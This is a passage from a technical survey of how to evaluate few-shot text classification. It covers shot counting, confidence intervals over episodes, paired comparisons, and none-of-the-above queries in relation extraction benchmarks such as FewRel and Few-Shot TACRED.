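Unlabelled texts can also act as extra examples that the number of shots doesn't include. Dopierre and colleagues tested a variant of the Prototypical Network that moves each prototype towards the unlabelled texts that seem to belong to its class. On 5-way episodes it gained 0.4 points on the Liu dataset and lost 2.4 on TREC, so the extra texts don't always help. FLEX nevertheless provides neither validation examples nor unlabelled texts for its test tasks, since someone with five examples of a class may have no easy way to collect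 more.

### Five per class or five in all

Some papers count examples per class and others count them in total. Among the earlier test suites that Bragg and colleagues reviewed, FewGLUE's 32 shots are the total for a whole task, while most of the others state a number per class.

The difference is much larger in recent work on prompting. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) tested language models on four intent datasets with 54 to 150 intents each. Each prompt contained five labelled examples in total, so at least 72 of Banking77's 77 intents had no example in a given prompt. *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ten examples in total on Banking77, CLINC150 and HWU64.

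Both teams choose these examples from the dataset's labelled training texts. Banking77 has 10,003 of these, or about 130 per intent. Meta-Sel picks a new set of examples for every query. It first learns from labelled pairs which similarities indicate that two texts have the same intent. It then scores each training text, mainly by how many distinctive words the text shares with the query. The prompt is short, but the system relies on a fully labelled dataset.

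| Use of Banking77 | Labelled examples the classifier receives at once | Labelled texts of the tested classes available |
|---|---|---|
| 10-way 5-shot episode | 50 | 50 |
| *PIVOT*, 5-shot split | 385 | 385 |
| Wang and Jia, five examples | 5 | About 10,000 |
| Xin and colleagues, ten examples | 10 | About 10,000 |

How the examples are chosen can matter far more than their number. On difficult Banking77 queries, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 2.1% with five random examples, close to the chance level of 1.3%, and 81.1% with five examples chosen by Meta-Sel. Five random examples include the right intent only about 6% of the time. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B scored 90.1% with three chosen examples, 92.3% with five and 92.9% with twenty. Accuracy rises much less here than it does from one to five examples per class in an episode, probably because the first few chosen examples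 usually include the right intent already.

Xin and colleagues also tested VoteK, a selection method that uses the same ten examples for every query, so at least 67 of the 77 intents in Banking77 never have an example in the prompt. The model must recognise those intents without one. Favouring example sets that cover more kinds of text raised VoteK's accuracy by up to 6.2 points, with the largest gain on HWU64.

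Meta-Sel's results on Banking77 are a poor guide for the bank, which has only five messages of each new type to choose from.

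## How uncertain an averaged accuracy is

A researcher who repeats a few-shot test will get a slightly different score, because the score depends on several random choices. The tester at the bank could have held out different request types, giving a different class split. An episode could have contained different classes, different labelled messages in its support set, or different messages to sort. A different training seed would have changed the classifier's starting weights and the order of its training episodes, and so could have produced a different classifier.

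Papers usually print one number after a ± sign, and it covers only some of the sources of uncertainty. Some authors train the classifier with several seeds, average the accuracy over many episodes for each seed, and report the standard deviation of those averages. Others take one trained classifier and report the standard deviation of its accuracy across episodes.

| Source of variation | Spread over five seeds, same class split | Spread over episodes, one trained classifier |
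|---|---|---|
| Class split | No | No |
| Classes in the episode | Only a small remainder | Yes |
| Support texts | Only a small remainder | Yes |
| Query texts | Only a small remainder | Yes |
| Training seed | Yes | No |

Episode sampling adds little variation because easy and hard episodes largely cancel out in an average of 1,000. The nearest-neighbour rule that Bao and colleagues tested shows roughly how much. It has no weights to train, so training randomness cannot affect it, but over five seeds its 1-shot accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points on five of the six datasets and 0.9 on Reuters. Their own method varied by 0.3 points on 5-shot Amazon episodes, so its training seed probably matters little there. The Prototypical Network varied by 2.7 points on the same dataset, and nearly all of that must come from training.

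Five seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.3 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9 points.

### Two kinds of ± in one table

Bragg and colleagues compared UniFew with the method of Bao and colleagues in a table that gives a mean and a "standard deviation" for each. These are some of the 5-way results, with the meta-trained version of UniFew:

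| Test | Bao and colleagues' method | UniFew |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1-shot | 62.7 ± 0.7 | 84.3 ± 8.9 |
| HuffPost, 1-shot | 43.1 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 6.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 1-shot | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 9.1 |
| Reuters, 5-shot | 96.0 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 2.0 |

The two columns almost certainly measure different things, which would explain why UniFew looks far less stable. The first column's deviations match those that Bao and colleagues published for five seeds. UniFew's are about as large as the spread over episodes that Bragg and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, for example 7.0 points on Amazon. If they used 90 episodes here too, the 8.9-point deviation would mean that the average is uncertain by about 1.8 points.

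Another table in the paper mixes standard deviations with confidence intervals. For Amazon episodes with varying numbers of classes and examples, it lists 79.5 ± 7.5 without meta-training and 82.1 ± 1.5 with it. The 7.5 is a standard deviation, and the 1.5 is a 95% confidence interval. The paper's full results give intervals of ±1.6 and ±1.5, so the two averages are about equally certain despite the fivefold difference in the table.

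Some authors report variances, which are even harder to compare. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard language tasks with five seeds and found variances from 0.07 to 18.22. Taking square roots gives standard deviations from 0.3 to 4.3 points.

### From a spread to an interval

If σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes and T is the number of independent episodes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average is

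average ± 1.96 × σ / √T.

With σ = 8 points, the interval is ±0.5 for 1,000 episodes and ±1.7 for 90. For five episodes the formula gives ±7.0, which is too narrow because five results are too few to estimate σ reliably. Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to ±9.9.

The value of σ depends partly on how many queries each episode has. Suppose that a classifier would get 80% of all possible queries right in every episode. With 25 queries per episode, luck in drawing them would still produce a standard deviation of

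√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08,

or 8 points. With 470 queries it would be 1.8 points. Bragg and colleagues used about 470 test texts per episode on average, so most of UniFew's spread of 7.5 points on Amazon must come from real differences in difficulty. Some episodes had more classes than others, or fewer examples, or categories that are harder to tell apart.

Using more queries per episode reduces only the part of the spread in accuracy that comes from which queries are drawn. Running more episodes does not reduce the spread at all, as Dhillon and colleagues stressed. If accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, about one user in twenty will get a result more than 16 points above or below the published average, however precisely the researchers measured that average.

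### How many episodes are enough

Running a thousand episodes takes little compute for a method that solves one equation per support set. UniFew trains a large network on each support set, which took about 96 seconds per episode in estimates by Bragg and colleagues. At that rate, 1,000 episodes would take 27 hours of training on one graphics processor for each dataset, or about 320 hours for the benchmark's twelve datasets. Labelling a test text took less than a second, so it might be better to run fewer episodes with more test texts in each.

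Bragg and colleagues used a simulation to choose the balance. For each combination of episodes and test texts that a given budget allowed, they repeated these steps 1,000 times:

1. Fix the classifier's true average accuracy at a value between 30% and 95%.
2. Give each episode its own accuracy, drawn from a normal distribution around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points.
3. Mark each test text right or wrong at random, according to its episode's accuracy.
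4. Calculate a 95% interval from the episodes and check whether it contains the true average.

An accurate 95% confidence interval contains the true average in about 95% of repetitions. In the simulations, the share of intervals that contained it was within one percentage point of 95% only with more than 60 episodes, regardless of the budget. Earlier text benchmarks had used one, five or ten episodes.

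The chosen design uses 90 episodes with about 470 test texts each, which fits into 48 hours of processor time. Increasing the budget from 36 to 48 hours narrowed the interval by 13%, while the next three increases narrowed it by only 9%, 7% and 5%.

The assumed standard deviation of 5 points was too low for most of the tests with unseen classes. Without meta-training, UniFew's few-shot accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.5 to 7.8 points on four of the five datasets used in these tests, and 3.2 on the fifth, Reuters. At 80% accuracy, the simulation's assumptions imply an interval of about ±1.1 points, but the actual intervals on those four datasets were about ±1.6. The simulation also treats every episode as independent, although real episodes often reuse the same texts.

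### Episodes that reuse the same texts

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, examined how this reuse affects confidence intervals. A tester can keep narrowing the calculated interval by drawing more episodes from a small dataset, but the extra episodes only recombine the same examples. They call the result a closed interval, the range of averages to expect if someone drew new episodes from the same data. An open interval also accounts for the data being a random sample, so it covers the averages to expect with new examples from the same source.

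To estimate open intervals, they draw an episode, remove its examples from the pool, and repeat this until too few classes have enough examples left for another episode. They then compute the interval from the episode accuracies using Student's t-distribution. They used only images, apart from some synthetic data. The table gives results for a linear classifier on a pretrained image encoder, with five classes per episode and, for each class, five support images and 15 queries.

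| Test images | Number of images | 600 episodes with reuse | Each image used at most once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Drawings | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

Each episode uses 100 images, so the 840 texture images are enough for only eight episodes without reuse. The open interval, computed from those eight episodes, is nearly nine times as wide as the closed one, computed from 600 episodes that reuse images. The two intervals imply a similar spread in accuracy between episodes, 6.5 points with reuse and 5.4 without, so the difference in width comes mainly from the number of episodes. The drawings are enough for far more than 600 episodes without reuse, and their open interval is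 narrower than their closed one.

The two procedures can also measure slightly different things. On traffic signs, the average fell by 6 points when no image appeared twice, much more than either interval allows for. Unequal class sizes are a likely reason, because when images aren't reused, the smaller classes run out first and the last episodes come only from the largest classes.

The next table applies the same calculation to text. It counts how many 5-way episodes each dataset's test classes can supply without reuse, again with 5 support texts and 15 queries per class. The intervals use Student's t and assume σ = 8 points for every dataset. For comparison, the usual formula gives ±0.5 points for 1,000 episodes with the same σ.

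| Dataset | Texts in the test classes | Episodes without reuse, at most | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 14,400 | 144 | ±1.3 |
| Amazon | 9,000 | 90 | ±1.7 |
| CLINC150 | 7,500 | 70 | ±1.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | About 6,590 | 65 | ±2.0 |
| Banking77 | About 4,590 | 43 | ±2.5 |
| RCV1 | 480 | 4 | ±12.7 |
| Reuters | About 220 | 2 | ±72 |

Reuters is the extreme case. Its eleven test classes have 20 articles each, and one episode uses all 20 articles of five classes. A second episode uses up another five classes, and the eleventh is left over. In a test with 1,000 such episodes, each article appears in about 455 of them. (Bragg and colleagues count 835 articles in the same eleven classes, which would allow at most eight separate episodes.)

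The Reuters interval of ±72 points is so wide mainly because two episodes give almost no information about the spread, so it does not mean the scores are worthless. The average over all possible episodes from a dataset is at least as good an estimate as the average over a few separate ones, since it uses the same texts in more combinations. But the formula for independent episodes does not apply to this average, because its episodes share texts. For new texts from the same source, the real uncertainty of a 1,000-episode average is therefore usually larger than the closed interval but smaller than the intervals in the table.

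Even the open intervals capture little of the uncertainty about new classes that comes from having so few test classes. The procedure removes the examples it has used but keeps their classes in the pool, so the 90 separate Amazon episodes all draw on the same nine categories. A tester can roughly estimate this uncertainty, without further training, by leaving out each test class in turn and checking how much the average changes.

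Evaluators of large language models have a similar problem when several test questions are about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treated such questions as a cluster when calculating standard errors, which on popular tests could be more than three times as large as the usual ones. For the same reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters instead of single answers.

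### Comparing two methods on the same episodes

Often a researcher mainly wants to know which of two methods is better. That takes far fewer episodes if both methods face the same ones. In this invented example, two classifiers each sort the messages of five episodes:

| Episode | Classifier A | Classifier B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 2 | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
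| 4 | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| 5 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Average | 74 | 71 | 3 |

Taken separately, the averages are 74 ± 13 and 71 ± 13, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. But A wins every episode by a similar margin, and the average difference is 3 ± 1.2. A paired test works with these differences. It gains precision because an episode that is hard for one classifier is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty disappears in the subtraction. In general,

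Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If two methods' accuracies have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two image methods on traffic signs. At that correlation, a paired test, which runs both methods on the same episodes, needs about a third as many episodes as a test that uses separate episodes for each method.

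Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between combinations of encoder and classifier on nine image datasets, without reusing images. They found a clear winner in 57 comparisons when they checked whether the two separate intervals overlapped, and in 94 when they used paired tests. Paired tests found more winners partly because the overlap check is strict, since two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly.

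Pairing also changed some conclusions. The usual test, which reuses images, showed a difference between methods in 114 comparisons. The paired test without reuse did not confirm a difference in 12 of these, and it reversed the result in one more, on traffic signs. The reversal may be due less to chance than to the changed mix of traffic signs, since the fine-tuned method in that comparison scored 9 points lower without reuse.

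Using fewer queries per class can bring another small gain. It makes each episode's accuracy noisier but leaves enough examples for more separate episodes. In the image experiments, the best compromise was one query per class for 1-shot episodes, about five for 5-shot and about seven for 10-shot, compared with the usual 15. With these numbers, paired tests found a winner in 97 comparisons instead of 94.

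A paired test requires the accuracy of both methods on every episode. Bragg and colleagues therefore fix the episodes for everyone who uses their benchmark and make individual results available. Researchers who copy a competing method's average accuracy from an earlier paper, as Gao and colleagues did in 2026, cannot run a paired test. Pairing also doesn't account for variation between training seeds. It compares two trained classifiers, and either might have done better or worse with a different seed.

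Large tables of results can also show differences that are due to chance. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this across all pairs, including those a researcher might leave out of the paper. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation from two models to several.

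### When the support set never changes

Pairing can also hide a problem if all methods share one unlucky support set. Dopierre and colleagues found a case of this in a benchmark of twelve small tasks that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Earlier researchers had used the same five labelled reviews per class in every experiment. Dopierre and colleagues tested each method with those reviews and then with newly drawn ones, averaging over five runs. All the methods used BERT.

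| Method | Fixed support reviews | Newly drawn support reviews | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network | 80.0 | 82.6 | +2.6 |
| Matching Network | 81.2 | 82.9 | +1.7 |
| Relation Network | 81.7 | 83.3 | +1.6 |
| Induction Network | 79.3 | 80.3 | +1.0 |
| Plain classifier | 80.7 | 79.8 | −0.9 |

For the few-shot methods, the change was about as large as the gains reported for new methods over older ones. It also changed their ranking. The plain classifier beat the Prototypical Network by 0.7 points with the fixed reviews but lost by 2.8 with new ones. Testing on more reviews would not have revealed this, because it would only have measured the effect of the same few labelled reviews more precisely.

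The choice of labelled examples usually matters most when there are few of them or the classifier is weak. *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a language model that learned from randomly chosen examples. The spread was 7.3 points in the setting where the model averaged 75.1% and 1.2 points in the one where it averaged 86.8%.

### Separating the sources

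Changing everything at once shows how much a score varies but not why. Changing one thing while holding the rest fixed can also mislead, because the result may depend on what was held fixed. For example, the order of the examples in a prompt might matter a lot for one set of examples and hardly at all for another.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, get around this by repeating the one-factor experiment many times. To study the order of examples, they fix everything else, try ten orders and calculate the standard deviation. They then fix everything else differently and try ten orders again, 20 times in all for in-context learning and 100 times for other methods. The average of these standard deviations is the contribution of order. The standard deviation of the averages from the repetitions measures the combined effect of everything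 else. Their importance score is

(contribution of the factor − effect of everything else) / total standard deviation.

If order contributes 4 points, everything else contributes 3, and the total is 5, the score is (4 − 3) / 5 = 0.2. A score above zero means that the factor matters more than all the others together.

They applied this to seven text datasets and found that in-context learning is not consistently sensitive to the order of its examples. Earlier studies had disagreed on this, partly because they had not separated the effect of order from the effect of which examples were chosen. The choice of examples mattered less when the prompt contained more of them, and their order mattered more when there were more classes. The tests used fixed sets of classes, so they don't measure how much the choice of unseen classes contributes. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is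 small by 2026 standards.

More recent work often separates just two sources of variation. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) trained text classifiers with 100 seeds each and measured the effect of the test data separately by resampling the test results. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied medical images, but its design would suit text equally well. It gave every method the same 20 support sets and trained three times on each with different seeds. It then averaged the three results for each support set, so the remaining spread comes mainly from the support sets.

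The medical image paper also reports the average over the four worst of the 20 support sets. This figure would be useful to the bank, which has only one set of labelled messages for its new request types and cannot tell in advance whether that set is a good one. For unseen text classes, a tester could calculate the same figure over episodes, provided that each episode has enough queries that unlucky queries aren't mistaken for a bad support set.

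## What changes when many inputs fit none of the classes

In almost every episode described so far, each query belongs to one of the available classes, but a help desk may receive questions that fit none of them. If the bank's software can choose only among the three new card types and a customer asks about a mortgage, every possible answer is wrong. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in relation classification, where most inputs fit no class.

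A relation classifier receives a sentence with two names marked. Sabo and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a report in *Wired* that Satya Nadella has taken over as managing director of Microsoft. The relation is "works for" if Nadella and Microsoft are marked, but if Nadella and *Wired* are marked, the sentence expresses none of the relations the user wants. Three names form six ordered pairs, and only one fits "works for", so even in a sentence with a wanted relation, most pairs don't have one.

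### FewRel, with and without a "none" answer

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built *FewRel*, a large few-shot dataset for this task. They matched Wikipedia sentences to facts in the database Wikidata, and human annotators removed sentences that did not themselves express the relation. For each relation, they kept only one sentence per pair of names, so that a classifier could not do well by memorising pairs. The dataset has 100 relations with 700 sentences each, split into 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test relations. Every query expresses one of the episode's relations.

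On 5-way 1-shot episodes, people scored 92.2% and the best system of 2018, a Prototypical Network, scored 69.2%. In *Matching the Blanks*, Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to recognise when two sentences mention the same pair of entities. They often blanked out the names, so the network had to use the rest of the sentence. After further training on 44,800 labelled FewRel sentences, their system scored 93.9%, which left little room for improvement on the dataset. The people, by contrast, had seen only one example of each relation and no relation names.

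Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *FewRel 2.0*, made the test harder in two separate ways. One was a new test set of biomedical sentences, on which their best method fell from 88.3% to 56.3% with one example per relation. The other was to include queries whose correct answer is none-of-the-above. These queries express test relations that the episode left out. The official benchmark uses rates of 15% and 50%, and the experiments also cover 0% and 30%. These are the 5-way 1-shot accuracies on the original Wikipedia sentences:

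| Method | 0% none | 15% none | 30% none | 50% none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-PAIR, must pick a relation | 88.3 | 73.6 | 63.0 | 44.0 |
| BERT-PAIR, may answer "none" | 76.7 | 77.7 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| Prototypical Network, must pick a relation | 80.7 | 67.9 | 58.2 | 40.6 |
| Prototypical Network, may answer "none" | 81.7 | 70.0 | 61.1 | 45.9 |

A model that can't answer "none" is wrong on every query that fits none of the relations, so its accuracy is roughly proportional to the share of queries that do fit one. When half the queries fit none, BERT-PAIR's accuracy drops to about half of its original 88.3%.

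The Prototypical Network treats "none" as a sixth class, whose support sentences come from other relations. This barely helps with one example per class. The scores with 0% and 50% none-of-the-above queries imply that it recognises only about 10% of those queries. One sentence poorly represents everything outside the five relations. With five examples per class, it recognises about 62%. Gao, Han and colleagues explain that examples of "none" come from different relations and lie far apart in the encoder's space.

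To detect queries that fit none of the relations, BERT-PAIR processes the query together with each support sentence and produces two scores, one for "same relation" and one for "different relation". It averages these over each relation's examples. The score for "none" is the lowest of the five average "different" scores, so the model chooses "none" only if even the most similar relation looks different enough. BERT-PAIR recognises about 84% of the none-of-the-above queries, but its accuracy on queries that do have a relation falls from 88.3% to 76.7% because it now rejects some of them.

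### Accuracy and F1

Suppose that only 25 of 1,000 queries express one of the five relations. Always answering "none" would then be 97.5% accurate but useless, as in the earlier example of the shop. Sabo and colleagues therefore report micro F1, which gives no credit for correct "none" answers. Let T be the number of queries for which the classifier names the right relation, A the number for which it names any relation, and R the number that express one of the five relations. Then

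precision = T / A,

recall = T / R,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2T / (A + R).

The program that always answers "none" identifies no relations correctly (T = 0), so its F1 is 0. A classifier that names a relation for all 1,000 queries (A = 1,000) finds many of the 25 that have one, but its F1 is at most 2 × 25 / (1,000 + 25), or 4.9%.

"Micro" scores pool the counts for all relations, so common relations weigh more than rare ones. If a classifier finds all 90 queries of a common relation and none of the 10 queries of a rare one, its micro recall is 90%, but its macro recall, the average of the two relations' recalls, is only 50%. The difference matters when classes are unbalanced, as they usually are in natural text. A help desk that cares equally about every request type should also look at the macro average.

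BERT-PAIR's results show how strongly F1 depends on the rate of none-of-the-above queries. The next table assumes that, at every rate, the classifier names the right relation for 76.7% of the queries that have one and correctly rejects 83.9% of the others. For simplicity, it also assumes that the classifier answers "none" for the remaining 23.3% of queries with a relation. If it named a wrong relation for some of them instead, precision and F1 would be lower.

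| None-of-the-above rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "none" | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.2 | 20.0 | 95.0 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 80.3 | 50.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| 80% | 82.5 | 80.0 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| 97.5% | 83.7 | 97.5 | 10.9 | 19.1 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Its accuracy rises as more queries fit none of the classes, but the relations it reports become much less reliable. When 97.5% of queries fit none of the classes, it finds about 19 of the 25 relations per 1,000 queries but also reports about 157 that aren't there, so only about 11% of the relations it reports are real.

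### Few-Shot TACRED

Sabo and colleagues built Few-Shot TACRED to meet their four conditions for a realistic test. FewRel 2.0 meets none of them fully.

| Condition | FewRel 2.0 | Few-Shot TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Some relations are rarer than others | 700 sentences for every relation | Frequencies as in the source texts |
| Most inputs express none of the user's relations | 15% or 50% | 97.5% |
| Many inputs express no training relation either | Every "none" query expresses one of the other test relations | "None" includes training relations, unlisted relations and no relation at all |
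| Inputs include pronouns and common nouns | Mostly names | Names, pronouns and common nouns |

The source is TACRED, an existing dataset of 106,264 sentences in which annotators looked for 41 relations. The conversion works like this:

1. Divide the relations into 25 for training, 6 for validation and 10 for testing.
2. Keep TACRED's own division of the sentences into training, validation and test sections.
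3. In each section, keep only the labels of that section's relations. Change every other label to "none".
4. For each episode, draw five of the ten test relations and K support sentences for each.
5. Draw the query at random from all the remaining test sentences. If it expresses none of the five relations, the correct answer is "none".

The high rate follows from steps 3 to 5. In TACRED's original test section, 78.6% of the sentences express none of the 41 relations. This rises to 94.8% when only ten relations count, and to 97.5% when each episode uses only five of those ten. Sabo and colleagues drew 150,000 episodes with one query each, and only about 3,750 of these queries express one of their episode's five relations.

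They compared BERT-PAIR with three methods that measure the similarity between a query and the prototype of each relation. The simplest answers "none" when no similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. To be right every time, this method needs

similarity to the right relation > threshold > similarity to any wrong relation

for all queries at once. Suppose that queries of one relation have a similarity of 0.9 to their own prototype and 0.7 to that of a neighbouring relation, while queries of a more varied relation reach only 0.6 with their own. No threshold is both above 0.7 and below 0.6. The second method replaces the threshold with the query's similarity to a learned "none" vector. This similarity might be 0.8 for the first group of queries and 0.5 for the second, and then both come out right. The third method learns 20 such vectors and uses the one closest to the query. The scores below are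 micro F1, and the FewRel 2.0 columns use its validation relations with a 50% none-of-the-above rate.

| Method | FewRel 2.0, 1-shot | FewRel 2.0, 5-shot | Few-Shot TACRED, 1-shot | Few-Shot TACRED, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-PAIR | 71.9 | 75.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Fixed threshold | 73.3 | 78.9 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| One "none" vector | 75.0 | 79.2 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| 20 "none" vectors | 75.2 | 80.1 | 12.4 | 30.0 |

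The best method's score fell from 80.1 on FewRel 2.0 to 30.0 on the harder Few-Shot TACRED with five examples, and from 75.2 to 12.4 with one. The methods also differed more on Few-Shot TACRED, where using 20 vectors instead of a threshold gained 16 points, compared with about 1 point on 5-shot FewRel 2.0.

The trained BERT model's 1-shot score of 12.4 is hardly better than that of a rule that checks only the types of the two marked items, such as a person and a city, and ignores the rest of the sentence. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024) tested this rule in *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*. If a support example has the same types, the rule predicts that example's relation, choosing at random if there are several. It scored 10.7, with 91.0% recall but only 5.7% precision. When Alam and colleagues reran the BERT method with 20 vectors, it scored 10.9.

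The errors fit this comparison. Sabo and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their model wrongly chose a relation, and in all 50 the query had the same two entity types as the chosen example. Word order also affected the model, which found 15.7% of the relations when the two entities appeared in the same order in the query and the example, but 11.0% when the order was reversed.

### Which difference lowers the score

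FewRel 2.0 and Few-Shot TACRED differ in several ways, so Sabo and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time, using the method with 20 vectors.

The none-of-the-above rate contributed most to the gap between FewRel and TACRED scores. Raising the rate to 97.5% on FewRel's own sentences, in both training and testing, closed 33 of the gap's 63 points with one example per class and 35 of its 50 points with five. The amount of training data explained little of the gap. Cutting FewRel's training set to the size of TACRED's lowered the score by 5 points with one example and 1.5 with five.

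The effect of pronouns and common nouns is less clear. On matched parts of Few-Shot TACRED with five examples, the model scored 33.5 on sentences with names only and 18.7 on sentences with names, pronouns or common nouns. With one example, it scored slightly lower on names only, 6.7 against 9.0. The five-example result suggests that names are easier, but the one-example result doesn't, and its scores are so low that the difference is hard to interpret.

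Another experiment measured how much a model's score drops because the classes are new. Sabo and colleagues trained the same kind of model on TACRED's training sentences for the ten test relations, then ran the same 5-way 5-shot test. It scored 61.2, compared with 30.0 for the model trained on the 25 training relations. More training data can't explain the difference, because TACRED's training section has 8,163 sentences with the 25 training relations and at most 4,849 with the ten test relations.

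The 31 points may slightly overstate how much new classes reduce performance, though. Step 3 of the conversion labels training sentences that express test relations "none" instead of removing them, so the few-shot model was trained to reject some of the relations it later had to accept. Something similar can happen in practice, since a bank's archive may contain early messages about a problem that gets its own request type only later. But a test that removed these sentences from training would separate the effect of a class being new from the effect of having learned to reject it.

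Even the model that trained on the test relations reached only 61.2 on Few-Shot TACRED, so new classes are only part of what makes it difficult. A low score there doesn't by itself show that a classifier adapts badly to new classes.

### How far this applies to other tasks

Closed episodes are still useful for diagnosis because they isolate the ability to tell new classes apart. If a classifier confuses "card not arrived" with "card charged twice", better detection of unrelated messages won't help. But closed accuracy can overstate performance even on queries that do have a relation. BERT-PAIR lost 11.6 points on these queries once "none" became a possible answer.

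Relation classification is an extreme case, because any sentence with two names can become an input, whether or not anyone cares how they are related. The 97.5% rate also depends on using five relations at a time. With all 41 TACRED relations, it would be 78.6%. Messages to a bank are more likely to fit a class, because customers write when they want something. If one message in five fitted none of the 43 request types, a classifier with BERT-PAIR's error rates would have 95% precision and an F1 of about 85.

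A tester therefore shouldn't choose one rate of none-of-the-above queries for every task. It would be more useful to report both the share of ordinary queries that the classifier labels correctly and the share of none-of-the-above queries that it rejects. A user who can estimate what share of their own queries fit no class could then calculate an approximate F1, as in the table above. This works only if the none-of-the-above queries in the test resemble those the user receives.

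For intents, it also matters where the unrelated messages come from. Sabo and colleagues contrast their "none" answer with out-of-domain detection, as Tan, Yu and colleagues defined it for text classification in 2019. An out-of-domain text belongs to none of the training classes, while a none-of-the-above query belongs to none of the classes in the current episode. If the bank tests only its three new types, a message about a forgotten PIN might be one of the forty old types, which would make it none-of-the-above but not out-of-domain. A request for a weather forecast is both. A classifier could reliably reject only one of these kinds, so a test with only one kind can't show how well it handles requests outside its scope.

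Rejection is also harder when classes have different numbers of examples. In the model of Cao and colleagues described earlier, a query's expected squared distance from its own prototype is 2V with one example and 1.2V with five, where V is the total variance of the class. If the bank answers "none" whenever the squared distance to every prototype is above 1.6V, it will tend to accept messages of a type with five examples and reject messages of a type with one. Unbalanced episodes like those of FLEX don't test for this problem if every query belongs to one of the classes.

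### Results with language models

In more recent papers, "few-shot" results on TACRED can come from quite different tests. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Learning* (2025) trains on 8, 16 or 32 examples of each relation and tests on the full test set, so no relation is unseen. *Few-shot Continual Relation Extraction via Open Information Extraction* (2025) gives a model new relations in several stages. Like earlier work, it leaves out TACRED's "no relation" sentences, about 80% of the dataset, but it adds its own "undetermined" relation. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares small tuned models with frontier models, which receive the full list of labels, including one for "none", but no examples.

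*Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) uses Few-Shot TACRED, with 50,000 episodes of three queries each. It tests four open-weight language models without training them on the task. The table compares its results with earlier ones.

| System | Year of results | 1-shot F1 | 5-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types only | 2024 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
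| BERT with 20 "none" vectors | 2021 | 12.4 | 30.0 |
| Soft-matching rules | 2024 | 24.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion parameters | 2026 | 14.5 | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 2026 | 22.0 | – |
| Gemma3, 12 billion parameters | 2026 | 33.9 | – |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | 35.4 | – |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, with four extra examples | 2026 | 39.4 | – |

The soft-matching rules come from the grammatical path between the two items in each support sentence. If a rule doesn't match a query exactly, a neural network scores how close the match is. Alam and colleagues found that soft matching did best on Few-Shot TACRED but not on two other datasets they had converted in a similar way. With one example, the method with 20 vectors scored highest on both, with 29.0 on *New York Times* articles and 9.7 on Wikipedia text. A ranking on Few-Shot TACRED alone is therefore weak evidence about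 which method handles "none" best.

The larger language models clearly improved on earlier 1-shot results but still produced many false positives. The largest Qwen3 model found 40.3% of the relations, but only 31.6% of its predictions were correct. If nearly all its false positives were on sentences with no target relation, its accuracy was about 96%, slightly below the 97% it would have got by always answering "none". The extra examples, either generated by the model itself or retrieved from unlabelled web text, raised its precision to 39.4% and lowered its recall slightly. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model, no choice of extra examples improved F1.

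The same models also did poorly on FewRel when most queries fit none of the classes. Chakma and colleagues built 5-way 1-shot episodes from six of its relations, with a 95% none-of-the-above rate. Without extra examples, the four models had F1 scores between 27.6 and 45.6. These scores aren't comparable with the 93.9% accuracy of 2019, but they show that a high score on closed FewRel didn't mean models could reliably classify its relations in ordinary text.

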